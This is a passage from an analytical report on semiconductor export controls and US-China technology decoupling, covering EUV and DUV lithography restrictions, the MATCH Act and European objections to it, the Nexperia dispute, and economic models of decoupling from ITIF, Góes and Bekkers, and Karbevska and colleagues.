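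Some plants outside China would lose access too. If an ally did not adopt the controls itself, the House text would bar its companies from supplying any plant that SMIC, Huawei or certain other Chinese companies own or have ever owned, wherever the plant is. The text also mentions plants "manufacturing at the direction of" such companies, which officials might read to include foreign foundries that take Chinese orders.

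Whether India and the Gulf are on the list of allowed buyers hardly matters in the first few years. Neither has a plant that uses EUV, and the factories India is now building will make older kinds of chips. A simulation that ends in 2029 can therefore set their demand for EUV machines to zero in every scenario. If it runs to 2040, their demand has to depend on the list, because a country that expects to be refused the machines will not attract a leading-edge plant.

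### Resale, parts and servicing

A restriction limited to allied buyers also needs to cover resale, because chipmakers sell old lithography machines, and an allied plant could later sell one it bought from the Netherlands to a buyer elsewhere. American law deals with this by controlling re-exports and transfers within a country as well as exports. The risk is fairly small for EUV, because few machines exist and ASML says it can account for each one remotely.

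Even so, American officials suspected in June 2026 that an EUV machine had reached China, which ASML denied. In theory, one machine running day and night at 220 wafers an hour could make about 1.9 million exposures a year, enough for 20 critical layers on 96,000 wafers. But a plant without ASML's engineers, software and spare parts could hardly come near that rate, and it might gain more from taking the machine apart to study it. A modeller would do better to treat a single diverted machine as early help to Chinese toolmakers than as extra chip capacity.

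A formal rule would have the most effect on parts and servicing, provided it covered DUV. The House bill defines servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice. The bill also covers components, so a buyer could not legally import a machine in pieces. AEI considers smuggling a machine in this way a real but secondary risk, since assembling a lithography machine from separately bought parts is far harder than buying a complete one.

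### How Chinese firms make advanced chips without EUV

The dispute has moved to DUV because that trade is still large. ASML supplies about 90% of the world's immersion machines, and Chinese buyers bought 70% of those it sold in 2024. Its sales to China that year totaled nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue.

SMIC uses these machines to make seven-nanometre chips. According to AEI, such a chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four DUV exposures each. AEI estimates that a Chinese plant uses one and a half to two times as much scanner time per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. In December 2024 the United States restricted software that adapts DUV machines to this work, but Chinese engineers have reportedly kept writing their own.

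SMIC sold its first seven-nanometre chips in 2022 and is now developing a five-nanometre process. AEI cites estimates that the newer process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20% of the chips work. If the cost figure is per wafer and 80% of TSMC's chips work, each working SMIC chip costs nearly six times as much as TSMC's ($1.45 \times 80/20$). Huawei, SMIC's main customer for these chips, can accept that cost as long as it cannot buy from TSMC and the Chinese government wants a domestic supply, but a company that had to compete on price could not.

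Chinese output is still small, at 1% to 2% of the capacity of the American-led chip industry by AEI's estimate. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, but most contained processors that TSMC made before sanctions took effect. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that go into accelerators. If each accelerator uses two, as the Ascend 910C does, that would be enough for about 800,000 again, this time from Chinese wafers.

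AEI thinks the machines are more than enough for this. It calculates that Chinese firms bought about 90 suitable immersion machines in 2024, each able to make up to 2.4 million exposures a year, and that these could support several million seven-nanometre wafers. The figure is an upper limit. If the immersion machines handled every step, each wafer would need 48 exposures for the critical layers (four for each of 12 layers) and 68 for the rest, or 116 in total, and the 90 machines could process about 1.9 million wafers a year. If simpler machines did everything except the critical layers, the total would be 4.5 million. Both results assume that the machines never stop and that their owners make nothing else, although many of them went to plants that make memory or ordinary chips.

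Huawei needs far less than that. Suppose a wafer has room for 80 large dies and only 20% of them work. Then 1.6 million good dies take 100,000 wafers, or 11.6 million exposures at 116 per wafer. Ten machines running half the time could make that many exposures. The number of scanners does not explain why China makes so few AI chips. Poor yields are one likely reason, and AEI itself names memory and packaging as bottlenecks too.

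### What closing the DUV gap would achieve

AEI recommends three changes. First, export controls should classify lithography machines by their physical capabilities, such as aperture and alignment accuracy, instead of by the kind of chip the buyer says it will make. A buyer's declaration is a weak safeguard, since SMIC has tested a machine designed for 28-nanometre chips on seven-nanometre production. Second, the United States and its allies should presume that they will refuse sales of such machines to any buyer in China. Much of the American system now relies on lists of named companies, so unlisted firms can buy machines that listed firms cannot. Third, ASML should stop servicing the capable machines already in China, which need specialised maintenance about every six months.

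The third change would probably matter most in the short run. Suppose, for illustration, that China has 300 immersion machines and would otherwise add 50 a year.

| After three years | Working machines | Below plan |
|---|---|---|
| No new restriction | 450 | 0% |
| No new machines, servicing continues | 300 | 33% |
| No new machines or servicing, 10% fail each year | 219 | 51% |
| No new machines or servicing, 30% fail each year | 103 | 77% |

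Even in the last row, China would have ten times as many machines as Huawei's 2026 target requires. If its government gave AI chips priority, the shortage would first affect memory, phones and cars. The restriction would start to limit AI chips if Huawei tried to make ten times that target, which would take about 100 machines at the yields assumed here. So AEI's case is stronger on how far China could expand by 2030 than on what it can make now. The failure rates are as uncertain here as they were for EUV, although DUV machines are simpler and Chinese engineers have had longer to learn them.

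### What happened when the United States acted alone

The United States could restrict its own toolmakers without waiting for other countries, and it partly did so between 2022 and 2024. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) studied the results in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. They matched U.S. measures against chip exports to China with monthly trade data from countries in the production chain, then measured short-term changes in exports from the United States and other countries.

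After the controls, American chip exports fell significantly, and exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose significantly. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that other countries did little to enforce American policy indirectly, and that controls imposed by one country may redirect a supply chain without constraining it.

The finding is evidence that models should let Chinese orders move to rival suppliers when the United States acts alone. It also supports the case for allied alignment and helps explain why alignment is hard, since the countries whose cooperation the United States wants earned more when it acted alone.

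The rise may also have causes other than redirected orders. A country that can no longer buy advanced chips has a reason to buy more machines of every kind and make chips itself. Chinese firms also expected the Dutch and Japanese controls to tighten, which gave them a reason to buy early and order less later. American toolmakers have factories in Singapore, so part of the increase there may have gone to American companies. These explanations have different implications for what allied controls would achieve. If firms were stockpiling, some of the extra trade was temporary, and aligning allied controls would prevent less trade than the raw increase suggests.

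### How the MATCH Act would force alignment

The United States used to adopt stricter chip controls first and then give the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The House text of the MATCH Act is meant to stop allies from following at their own pace.

1. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and the Chinese plants that the law covers. The equipment must include all DUV immersion machines, however accurate or inaccurate they are.
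2. American diplomats meanwhile ask each supplier country to ban sales of this equipment to China and to refuse licences for servicing at the listed plants.
3. After 150 days, the departments certify that the allies have complied or name those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
4. For any ally that has not complied, the United States applies the controls itself, by claiming jurisdiction over the machines or by restricting the American components inside them.

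The last step relies on the Foreign Direct Product Rule and related powers. The House text covers foreign products with any controlled American content, as well as products containing chips designed or made with American technology. ASML's machines would qualify because their light sources are American. If ASML kept servicing Chinese plants in violation of the rule, the United States could in theory fine the company, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology.

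The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has the same deadline and the same exemption for existing foreign-owned plants, but a softer tone. It calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path" and asks officials to consider positive incentives. Officials would have to certify that diplomacy with an ally had failed before applying U.S. controls to it. Under the Senate text, a Chinese tool is good enough to make a control pointless if advanced chipmakers outside China would be just as willing to use it.

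Chinese buyers could stock up before the deadline, a risk both versions acknowledge. If the original text became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or on 28 August with the extension. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion machines a year, China could buy about 37 machines in the shorter period and 59 in the longer one, unless the Dutch government refused the licences. A model that starts the ban on the day of enactment would leave out these purchases.

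Congress has changed the bill since April. Tom's Hardware reported that an early amendment dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools. In July lawmakers moved to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays that Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December.

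Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But the defence bill text released on 8 December included it. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that the House could vote that week. They quote Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, who said the new version was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. Analysts should therefore check the final wording before they reuse the April definitions, especially the exemption for foreign-owned plants.

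### Objections from Europe, China and ASML

The Dutch government objects first to the United States deciding where ASML can sell. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December. Two days later he announced a letter from his cabinet to Congress, following one from the Dutch parliament (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026). Sjoerdsma then planned to visit Washington to argue against the bill.

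Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites POLITICO. Germany has a direct interest because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Zeiss warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately. After the meeting, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

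Šefčovič added that European controls work and that there is no leakage. His claim is compatible with the Joint Research Centre's finding, because he was defending the enforcement of European rules, while the study measured trade that those rules may well have allowed. American supporters of the bill object mainly to this legal trade. Senator Ricketts, the bill's chief sponsor in the Senate, argues that controls should apply uniformly to American and allied companies (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican supporter in the House, says the bill would prevent sales of the most advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

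A practical version of the sovereignty objection is that the deadline is too short. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, points out that the Netherlands and Japan would need slow legislative work to adopt such controls. The American office that would negotiate with them has also lost many of its experts. Benson and Linafelter go too far when they write that neither country can control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on dual-use exports, because the Netherlands put its own controls on DUV machines in 2023. But even with willing governments on both sides, the Dutch rule came eight months after the first American controls, so 150 days looks very short for unwilling ones.

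Estimates of what ASML would lose vary with the scope of the ban. Sjoerdsma warned that the company might be unable to do business in China at all. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. China accounted for 27% of ASML's 2025 revenue, or about €8.8 billion, according to CSIS, so $9 billion would be most of its sales there. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss of about 10% of forecast 2028 revenue, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026).

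The smaller estimate is a more plausible measure of lasting damage. China's share of ASML's revenue has already fallen to about 20% in 2026, and customers elsewhere want more immersion machines than the company can build. They would buy some of the machines that China no longer could. Lost service income would be harder to replace because it depends on machines already in China.

ASML also argues that a ban would defeat its own purpose by speeding up the development of Chinese tools, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). Chinese experts make a similar case in Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times. Beijing had already denounced the bill in July as a threat to global supply chains. The effect is plausible, since Chinese chipmakers that can buy from ASML have little reason to accept worse domestic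 machines. But China began pushing its chipmakers towards domestic tools well before this bill. In December 2025 it told them to buy at least half of their equipment at home, and domestic lithography still meets only about 1% of their needs. A ban would add to this pressure, but the evidence does not show by how much.

### The risk to memory supply

Benson and Linafelter see the most immediate commercial danger in memory chips. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and data centres were expected to take 70% of the year's supply. China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML's machines. If they lost servicing and new deliveries, their output would suffer during a shortage, and buyers of phones, computers and servers around the world would pay more.

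The direct loss of DRAM supply would be small at first. CXMT had about 5% of the DRAM market in late 2025, so a one-fifth drop in its output would cut world supply by only about 1%. It is not among the three companies that sell HBM in quantity, so the loss would affect accelerators mainly through higher prices and competition for the same memory plants. Any immersion machines diverted from China to Korean or American memory makers would make up some of the difference, but not for a year or more.

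World memory supply depends more on whether the final law keeps the exemption for foreign-owned plants than on how it treats CXMT. SK hynix had 34% of the DRAM market and makes a large part of its output in Wuxi. If the Wuxi plant made two-fifths of that output, it would account for nearly 14% of world supply, almost three times CXMT's share. Samsung also has a large memory plant in China. According to CSIS, both companies have one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines for their Chinese plants.

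## A technology decoupling between the United States and China

The EUV rules and the MATCH Act limit what China can buy. A technology decoupling also limits what China can sell, and it can affect every stage of the supply chain, from refined metals to rented computing power. The term "decoupling" covers so many possible bans that two studies of it may simulate different events.

### Three choices that define a decoupling

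An analyst has to choose which goods the two sides stop trading, how much of that trade stops, and whether other countries join in.

The narrowest decoupling covers the most advanced accelerators and the tools for making them, many of which China already can't buy. A wider one covers all chips, and the widest covers all trade. A decoupling may also be partial, because a ban covers only listed companies or because some goods get through despite it.

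The choice of partners matters a great deal because so much of the industry is in third countries. Buyers in China bought $151 billion of chips in 2024, 24% of world sales, according to *Decoupling Risks*, a November 2025 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. American firms supplied about $77 billion of that, or half. Chinese chipmakers' worldwide sales were only $28 billion. Assuming Chinese firms sold all their chips at home and no other supplier could expand, China would lose half its chips by value if only American firms left, and 81% if every foreign supplier did.

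A model also needs a rule for countries that take neither side. If Malaysia or India is allowed to trade with both sides, goods can pass through them, and the two halves of the network never fully separate.

### What China would lose

Chinese companies that rent American computing power would lose it first. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would run short next. Every new accelerator needs it, so a Chinese accelerator maker cut off from Korean and American suppliers could keep building only until its stocks ran out, unless a Chinese firm such as CXMT replaced those suppliers. Washington restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, so today's baseline already includes part of this loss.

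A ban on accelerators would let Chinese data centres keep the ones they have but stop them from adding more. Huawei could fill some of the gap, though its output is still small.

Losing American chipmaking equipment would affect China much as losing lithography machines would. American companies are strong in etching, deposition and inspection tools, so a decoupling could leave a new Chinese plant unfinished even if it could still buy lithography machines from the Netherlands.

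The effects of losing design software would probably take longest to appear, because Chinese engineers could keep using the versions they already have. The US government stopped sales of this software to China for several weeks in 2025, but that was too short a time to show much about these effects.

### What the United States would lose

American chipmakers would lose Chinese revenue at once. Their customers would notice nothing until stocks of Chinese goods ran down.

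Refined minerals are one such good. Gallium goes mainly into radio, power and laser chips, and hardly at all into processors, so a shortage would affect AI data centres through their power supplies and optical links. Mature chips, which factories make with older processes, are another. Cars, household appliances and servers use them in large numbers. A server with eight accelerators worth hundreds of thousands of dollars can't run if it lacks a power-control chip that costs a dollar.

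Chinese plants also package chips and assemble phones and computers for American brands. Those brands could move the work to Vietnam, India or Mexico, but they would first have to test the new plants and find suppliers nearby.

Both governments have already restricted many of these links.

| Link | Restrictions by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EUV machines to China | The Netherlands has licensed none since 2019 |
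| Other chipmaking equipment to China | The United States has had controls since 2022 and the Netherlands since 2023, but many older tools are still on sale |
| Leading accelerators to China | US rules ban them, and Congress is moving to put a ban on Nvidia's Blackwell chips into law |
| HBM to China | The United States introduced controls in December 2024 |
| Design software to China | Sales resumed in July 2025 after the halt |
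| American goods to companies that listed Chinese firms own | Washington has suspended its rule until 10 January 2027 |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China has suspended its ban until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Chinese rare earths to foreign buyers | China has suspended the controls of October 2025 until 10 January 2027 |
| Micron's memory to China | China has barred it from critical infrastructure since 2023 |

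Three of these entries expire in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives the end date for the US suspension. China's pause on new rare earth controls ends the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), which adds that Beijing is negotiating a more lasting trade deal with Washington. The ban on gallium and the other metals returns about two weeks later unless Beijing renews the pause, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

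A baseline that starts in December 2026 therefore can't assume that the present rules will continue. If neither government extends its suspensions, controls on both sides will tighten within a few weeks, and the baseline will already include a partial decoupling. An analyst should run the model with and without an extension, because the same full decoupling will look much milder against the no-extension baseline.

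### Chinese countermeasures

China's 2024 notice on metals bans dual-use exports to American military users. It also bars, in principle, exports of dual-use gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and tightens checks on graphite. Beijing has suspended the restrictions on these materials, but the ban on exports to military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

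The military ban is hard to model because germanium can legally be sold to an American maker of optical fibre but not to a maker of night-vision sights. Each link needs a label for the final user as well as the destination. Trade also remains restricted under the suspension. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, before it banned sales to the United States, and officials can delay a licence without announcing it.

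The rare-earth controls are broader. China introduced the first set in April 2025 and widened it considerably in October, when it also added controls on certain industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology. Under the October rules, China claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does for goods made with American technology under the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Such a rule can cut supply links that neither start in China nor end in the United States, such as one between a Japanese magnet maker and a Dutch toolmaker. The ministry's short statement in November gave no details, and it is unclear whether the pause also covers the April controls.

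Beijing can also respond by replacing foreign goods with domestic ones. For example, it requires chipmakers to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. ITIF notes that Micron decided to stop supplying server chips to China after the 2023 ban on its products in critical infrastructure. These measures are much harder to reverse than an export ban. Beijing can lift a ban on gallium exports overnight, but a plant that has spent a year adapting its production to a Chinese tool has little reason to switch back. A model can therefore represent a mineral ban as a link that closes and reopens, but it should represent a domestic purchasing rule as a permanent drop in demand for the foreign product.

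### The break at Nexperia

A dispute that began in 2025 broke a supply chain for mature chips between Europe and China. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips that cars use by the hundred. It made many of its wafers in Europe and sent them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging and testing. The head of Nexperia's Chinese business said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* that about 70% of the company's shipments came from that plant.

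In September 2025, when Wingtech was already on an American list of restricted companies, the United States issued a rule on affiliates that would have extended the restrictions to its subsidiary Nexperia. At almost the same time, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions, and a Dutch court suspended its Chinese chief executive. China blocked Nexperia's exports from Dongguan, and the Dutch head office then stopped sending wafers there. Within weeks, carmakers in several countries warned that production might stop.

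Many companies make transistors and diodes, so Nexperia's products are not a chokepoint by the usual measure. But a carmaker must test a replacement part before using it, so in the first months the supply worked like a fixed recipe, with no substitutes. A buyer that relied on Nexperia for a part, had two months' stock and lost 70% of its deliveries would run short after $2/0.7 \approx 2.9$ months.

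Rebuilding the supply chain took much longer. The Chinese business started looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025, and by September 2026 it had gradually rebuilt the chain and resumed work at Dongguan. By this account, replacing a foreign supplier of very simple chips took between nine months and a year. The account comes from an interested party, but Nexperia, its opponent, broadly agrees on the facts. Nexperia alleges in its lawsuit that the Chinese side built a separate supply chain that now competes with it, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Wingtech disputes the allegations and the damages.

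The damages sought in court are a poor measure of the economic cost. *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and others. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion) from Nexperia and other defendants, according to *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (Zhang, 2026). Each side is counting its own losses and blaming the other, and neither figure includes carmakers' losses.

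The courts have also kept the dispute going. In November 2025, China began allowing civilian exports from Dongguan again and the Dutch government suspended its order. The two halves of the company were still in dispute a year later, when an Amsterdam court imposed interim measures on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million, and ordered it to withdraw some of its claims in China. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are looking for investors. They deny planning to divide the company, although Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). A simulation that restores every link on the day a ban ends would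 leave out this continuing conflict.

A model with one node per company would also not show the break itself, because the link that failed connected two parts of the same firm.

### How lost sales become lost research and jobs

ITIF estimates what American chipmakers would lose if they couldn't sell to China. Its four scenarios differ only in how complete the decoupling is. American firms lose all of their Chinese sales, half of them, a quarter, or 10%, which represents a ban on sales to listed companies. Simple multiplication gives the other results:

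$$\text{research lost} = 0.177 \times \text{sales lost}$$

$$\text{industry jobs lost} = \frac{\text{sales lost}}{\text{sales per worker}}$$

American chipmakers spent 17.7% of their revenue on research and development in 2024. Their revenue was $318 billion, or roughly $920,000 for each of the approximately 345,000 American jobs they supported. At those ratios, losing all $76.7 billion of Chinese sales would cut research spending by about $14 billion and eliminate about 83,000 jobs. ITIF multiplies the job losses by 5.7 to include jobs that the industry supports elsewhere, such as in logistics companies and restaurants, which adds almost 500,000.

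| Share of Chinese sales lost | Sales lost in first year | Research lost in first year | Sales lost in year ten | Research lost in year ten | Industry jobs lost by year ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $76.7 billion | $14 billion | $91.1 billion | $16.6 billion | 117,386 |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | $7 billion | $45.5 billion | $8.3 billion | 58,693 |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | $3 billion | $22.8 billion | $4.2 billion | 29,346 |
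| 10% | $7.7 billion | $1 billion | $9.1 billion | $1.7 billion | 11,739 |

Firms from other countries take over the lost sales in proportion to their current world market shares for each type of chip. After a full decoupling, South Korean firms gain $20.6 billion in the first year, mostly in memory chips. EU firms gain $15.3 billion, Taiwanese firms $14.1 billion, Japanese firms $12.3 billion and Chinese firms only $9.1 billion. ITIF assumes that the United States decouples without its partners and doesn't use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to stop other countries' firms from taking these sales. The estimate covers only American chip sales to China, so it leaves out American toolmakers' losses and the effects of any shortage of Chinese minerals.

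The first-year sales figure is a sound measure of the sales at stake, but it probably overstates the loss because ITIF assumes that American firms can't sell the chips to anyone else. If Korean memory makers send $16 billion more memory to China while their plants are full, they have that much less for other customers, and Micron can sell to those customers instead. In the tight market of 2026, this could offset much of the loss in memory sales. Many chips sold in China also go into phones and computers for export. If assembly moves to Vietnam, the chip sales move with it. A full decoupling in which American firms redirect half their China chip sales to other buyers at the same price costs the same as ITIF's 50% scenario.

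ITIF's treatment of Chinese demand is odd. It assumes that China's share of world chip purchases, which was 24% in 2024, returns to its ten-year average, which ITIF's other figures imply is about 32%. Chinese demand would then grow from $151 billion to about $266 billion in five years, but ITIF assumes that American sales to China grow by only about 1.7% a year, their rate from 2020 to 2024. As a result, the American share of the Chinese market falls from 51% to about 31% in five years even without decoupling. ITIF reports a share of 28.3% for the mildest scenario, so almost all of the fall in that scenario comes from the baseline, though a reader could easily attribute it to export controls.

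The dollar losses depend on the 1.7% growth rate but not on that assumption. Chinese chipmakers are trying to replace American suppliers regardless of US policy. If American sales to China would have shrunk by 5% a year anyway, the year-ten loss from a full decoupling would be about $46 billion, half of ITIF's estimate. ITIF's baseline also keeps Chinese firms' share of the world market at about 6% for ten years, so it leaves out the catching-up that ITIF warns about.

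The research and job figures are even weaker. ITIF calls its constant research share conservative because companies usually cut the share when revenue falls. But they might raise it to protect their next product. In 2024, when world chip sales rose by 19%, American firms' research share was below its ten-year average of 18.3%, which may be a sign that research spending changes less than revenue does. ITIF says it couldn't determine how employment responds to sales, so it assumed that the two move in proportion. Using the multiplier of 5.7 also assumes that people who lost those other jobs would find no other work.

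In the model, cuts to research spending do not affect later years. The results therefore neither support nor contradict ITIF's main warning about innovation, which is that American firms would fall behind as their research budgets shrank. After a full decoupling, the modeled American share of the world market rises from 37.8% in year five to 39.5% in year ten because the lost Chinese sales grow more slowly than the world market.

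### A trade model in which ideas travel with goods

Góes and Bekkers (2023), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, model the effect on innovation for whole economies. They divide the world into a Western and an Eastern bloc, with no neutral group, according to how countries vote at the United Nations. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Latin America go with the United States, while India, Russia and much of Africa and Southeast Asia go with China.

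The simulation separates the blocs by raising iceberg trade costs, which work as if part of every shipment melted on the way. Full decoupling adds about 160 percentage points to these costs, so for a good that could otherwise cross at no extra cost, a buyer must pay for 2.6 units to receive one. Trade between the blocs then falls by 98%. In a milder version, each bloc raises its tariffs on the other by 32 percentage points.

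In most trade models the damage ends with dearer goods. Góes and Bekkers add a second loss, because companies learn from the inputs they buy. The productivity of sector $i$ in region $d$ grows each year by

$$\Delta\lambda_d^i = \alpha\,\Gamma(1-\beta)\sum_j \eta_d^{i,j}\sum_s \left(\lambda_s^j\right)^{\beta}\left(\pi_{sd}^{i,j}\right)^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures productivity, $\eta_d^{i,j}$ is the share of input $j$ in the sector's spending on inputs, and $\pi_{sd}^{i,j}$ is the share of that input from region $s$. The parameter $\alpha$ is the rate at which new ideas appear, $\beta$ is the strength of learning from suppliers, and $\Gamma(1-\beta)$ is a constant.

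Suppose a country has a productivity of 1 and buys half of its only input at home and half from a foreign region with a productivity of 4. With $\beta$ at 0.44, the inner sum is

$$1^{0.44} \times 0.5^{0.56} + 4^{0.44} \times 0.5^{0.56} \approx 1.93$$

If the country has to buy everything at home, the sum falls to 1, and productivity grows only about half as fast. If it can replace the foreign supplier with a bloc partner no more productive than itself, the sum is 1.36. If it keeps buying 2% from the advanced supplier, the sum is 1.19, nearly a fifth higher than if it bought nothing from that supplier. In the formula, then, even a very small share of imports makes a large difference. That seems plausible for machines, since engineers can learn a lot from a single one, and it means that a decoupling that let some imports through would slow Chinese learning much less than a complete one.

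Góes and Bekkers set $\beta$ to 0.44 because that value best reproduced economic growth between 2004 and 2019. It gave a simulated average across regions of 3.64% a year, close to the actual 3.60%, while 0.50 would have given 5.04%. However, poor countries catch up for many reasons besides imports, such as better schools. Góes and Bekkers account for growth in labour and capital, but any other cause of catching up would make $\beta$ too high and exaggerate the losses.

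Full decoupling lowers real income by 1% to 8% in Western regions (median 4%) and by 8% to 12% in Eastern ones (median 10.5%). These figures compare cumulative income up to 2040. The West loses mainly because goods become more expensive, and its innovation hardly changes. The East also loses access to its most productive suppliers. India loses 1% to 2% without the learning effect and 7% to 10% with it.

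Losses also depend on which bloc a region joins. When Góes and Bekkers move Latin America to the Eastern bloc, the region's losses at least double. China's loss shrinks by about one percentage point because it gains a richer partner.

Decoupling in electronic equipment alone lowers real income by between 0.4% and 1.9%. China's productivity in that sector falls about as much as under full decoupling, but its other sectors are barely affected. This result is the closest to a technology decoupling, but it is only a rough guide to chips because the sector includes household appliances and cables as well as processors. Buyers can also always substitute other goods at some price, and ASML's machines have no special role. Real income is also a different measure from ITIF's lost sales, because workers and capital that leave one industry can produce something else.

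Later work mostly changes the estimated losses for the first years. Elliott and Jackson's 2025 model, in which firms can't yet change their mix of inputs, gives far larger short-run losses than a model with smooth substitution, so the 0.4% to 1.9% range is a poor guide to a decoupling's first twelve months. Köse and colleagues found that links between Chinese and American chip firms have recently declined, so part of the loss that Góes and Bekkers estimated may already have occurred.

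### Products with no other supplier

Karbevska and colleagues looked for products that would become unobtainable among the suppliers of the electric-vehicle industry, which a model of whole sectors can't identify. Their network combines company links from Bloomberg, the car-industry database Marklines and a public list of mines. Where the data didn't name the products, a language model extracted them from company websites. Three smaller language models then sorted 66,745 product names into 1,102 categories.

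For every supplier in an excluded country, a program lists the supplier's products and searches the permitted countries for another company that makes the same category of product. If it finds none, it marks the product as irreplaceable and counts the customer as affected. "Friendshoring" limits firms to buying within a group of countries, and "reshoring" limits them to their own. "China+1" is milder than a decoupling because it adds a second source outside China and leaves the Chinese one in place.

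| Policy | Countries that apply it | Irreplaceable products | Companies affected, highest counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China+1 | North America | 13 | United States 21 |
| China+1 | Europe | 14 | Germany 16, France 6, Spain 3 |
| China+1 | Asia | 12 | Taiwan 65, Japan 25, South Korea 10 |
| Friendshoring | North America | 503 | United States 369, Canada 70, Mexico 21 |
| Friendshoring | Europe | 552 | Germany 123, Britain 99, Spain 51 |
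| Friendshoring | Asia | 307 | China 224, Japan 123, South Korea 81 |
| Friendshoring | 19 close US allies | 367 | United States 170, Japan 118, South Korea and Germany 73 each |
| Friendshoring | Those allies and about 100 other countries | 256 | Japan 77, United States 75, Germany 52 |
| Reshoring | North America | 676 | United States 460, Canada 148, Mexico 36 |
| Reshoring | Europe | 769 | Germany 192, Britain 158, Spain 113 |
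| Reshoring | Asia | 780 | China 378, Japan 287, Taiwan 237 |

Decoupling affects far fewer American companies when they can buy from a wider group of partners. Of the 1,322 American companies in the data, 28% are affected if they may buy only in North America, 13% if they may buy from all close allies, and 6% if they may buy from most of the world except China, Russia and other high-risk countries. Taiwan is the most exposed to China, which complicates any decoupling that relies on Taiwanese chip plants.

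Friendshoring also made the network more international. When the 19 allies bought only from each other, the average number of foreign links per company rose from 1.87 to 2.49, because firms needed several new suppliers to replace one that had made many products. More links mean more contracts to manage, though the researchers didn't estimate the cost.

The counts could be too high or too low. Brake pedals are among the products that supposedly have no maker outside China, which is hard to believe and suggests gaps in the data or mistakes in the sorting. The published procedure also appears to check everything a supplier makes, even if the customer buys only one item. Both problems would inflate the counts, while ignoring suppliers' capacity lowers them. The categories are also far too coarse for chips. A category such as "brake control unit" contains many different chips, and Nexperia's customers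 found that even simple ones can't be swapped at short notice.

The study also includes little about what China would lose. The nearest case is friendshoring in Asia, which leaves 224 Chinese companies without a supplier but still allows Chinese companies to buy from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In a decoupling with partners, all three would be on the US side.

### Whether decoupling speeds up Chinese self-sufficiency

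Opponents of decoupling argue that it would help China build the semiconductor industry the US government wants to hold back, because Chinese chipmakers would gain customers who now prefer American products and could spend the revenue on research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) makes this argument and adds that other countries' firms would gain in the same way.

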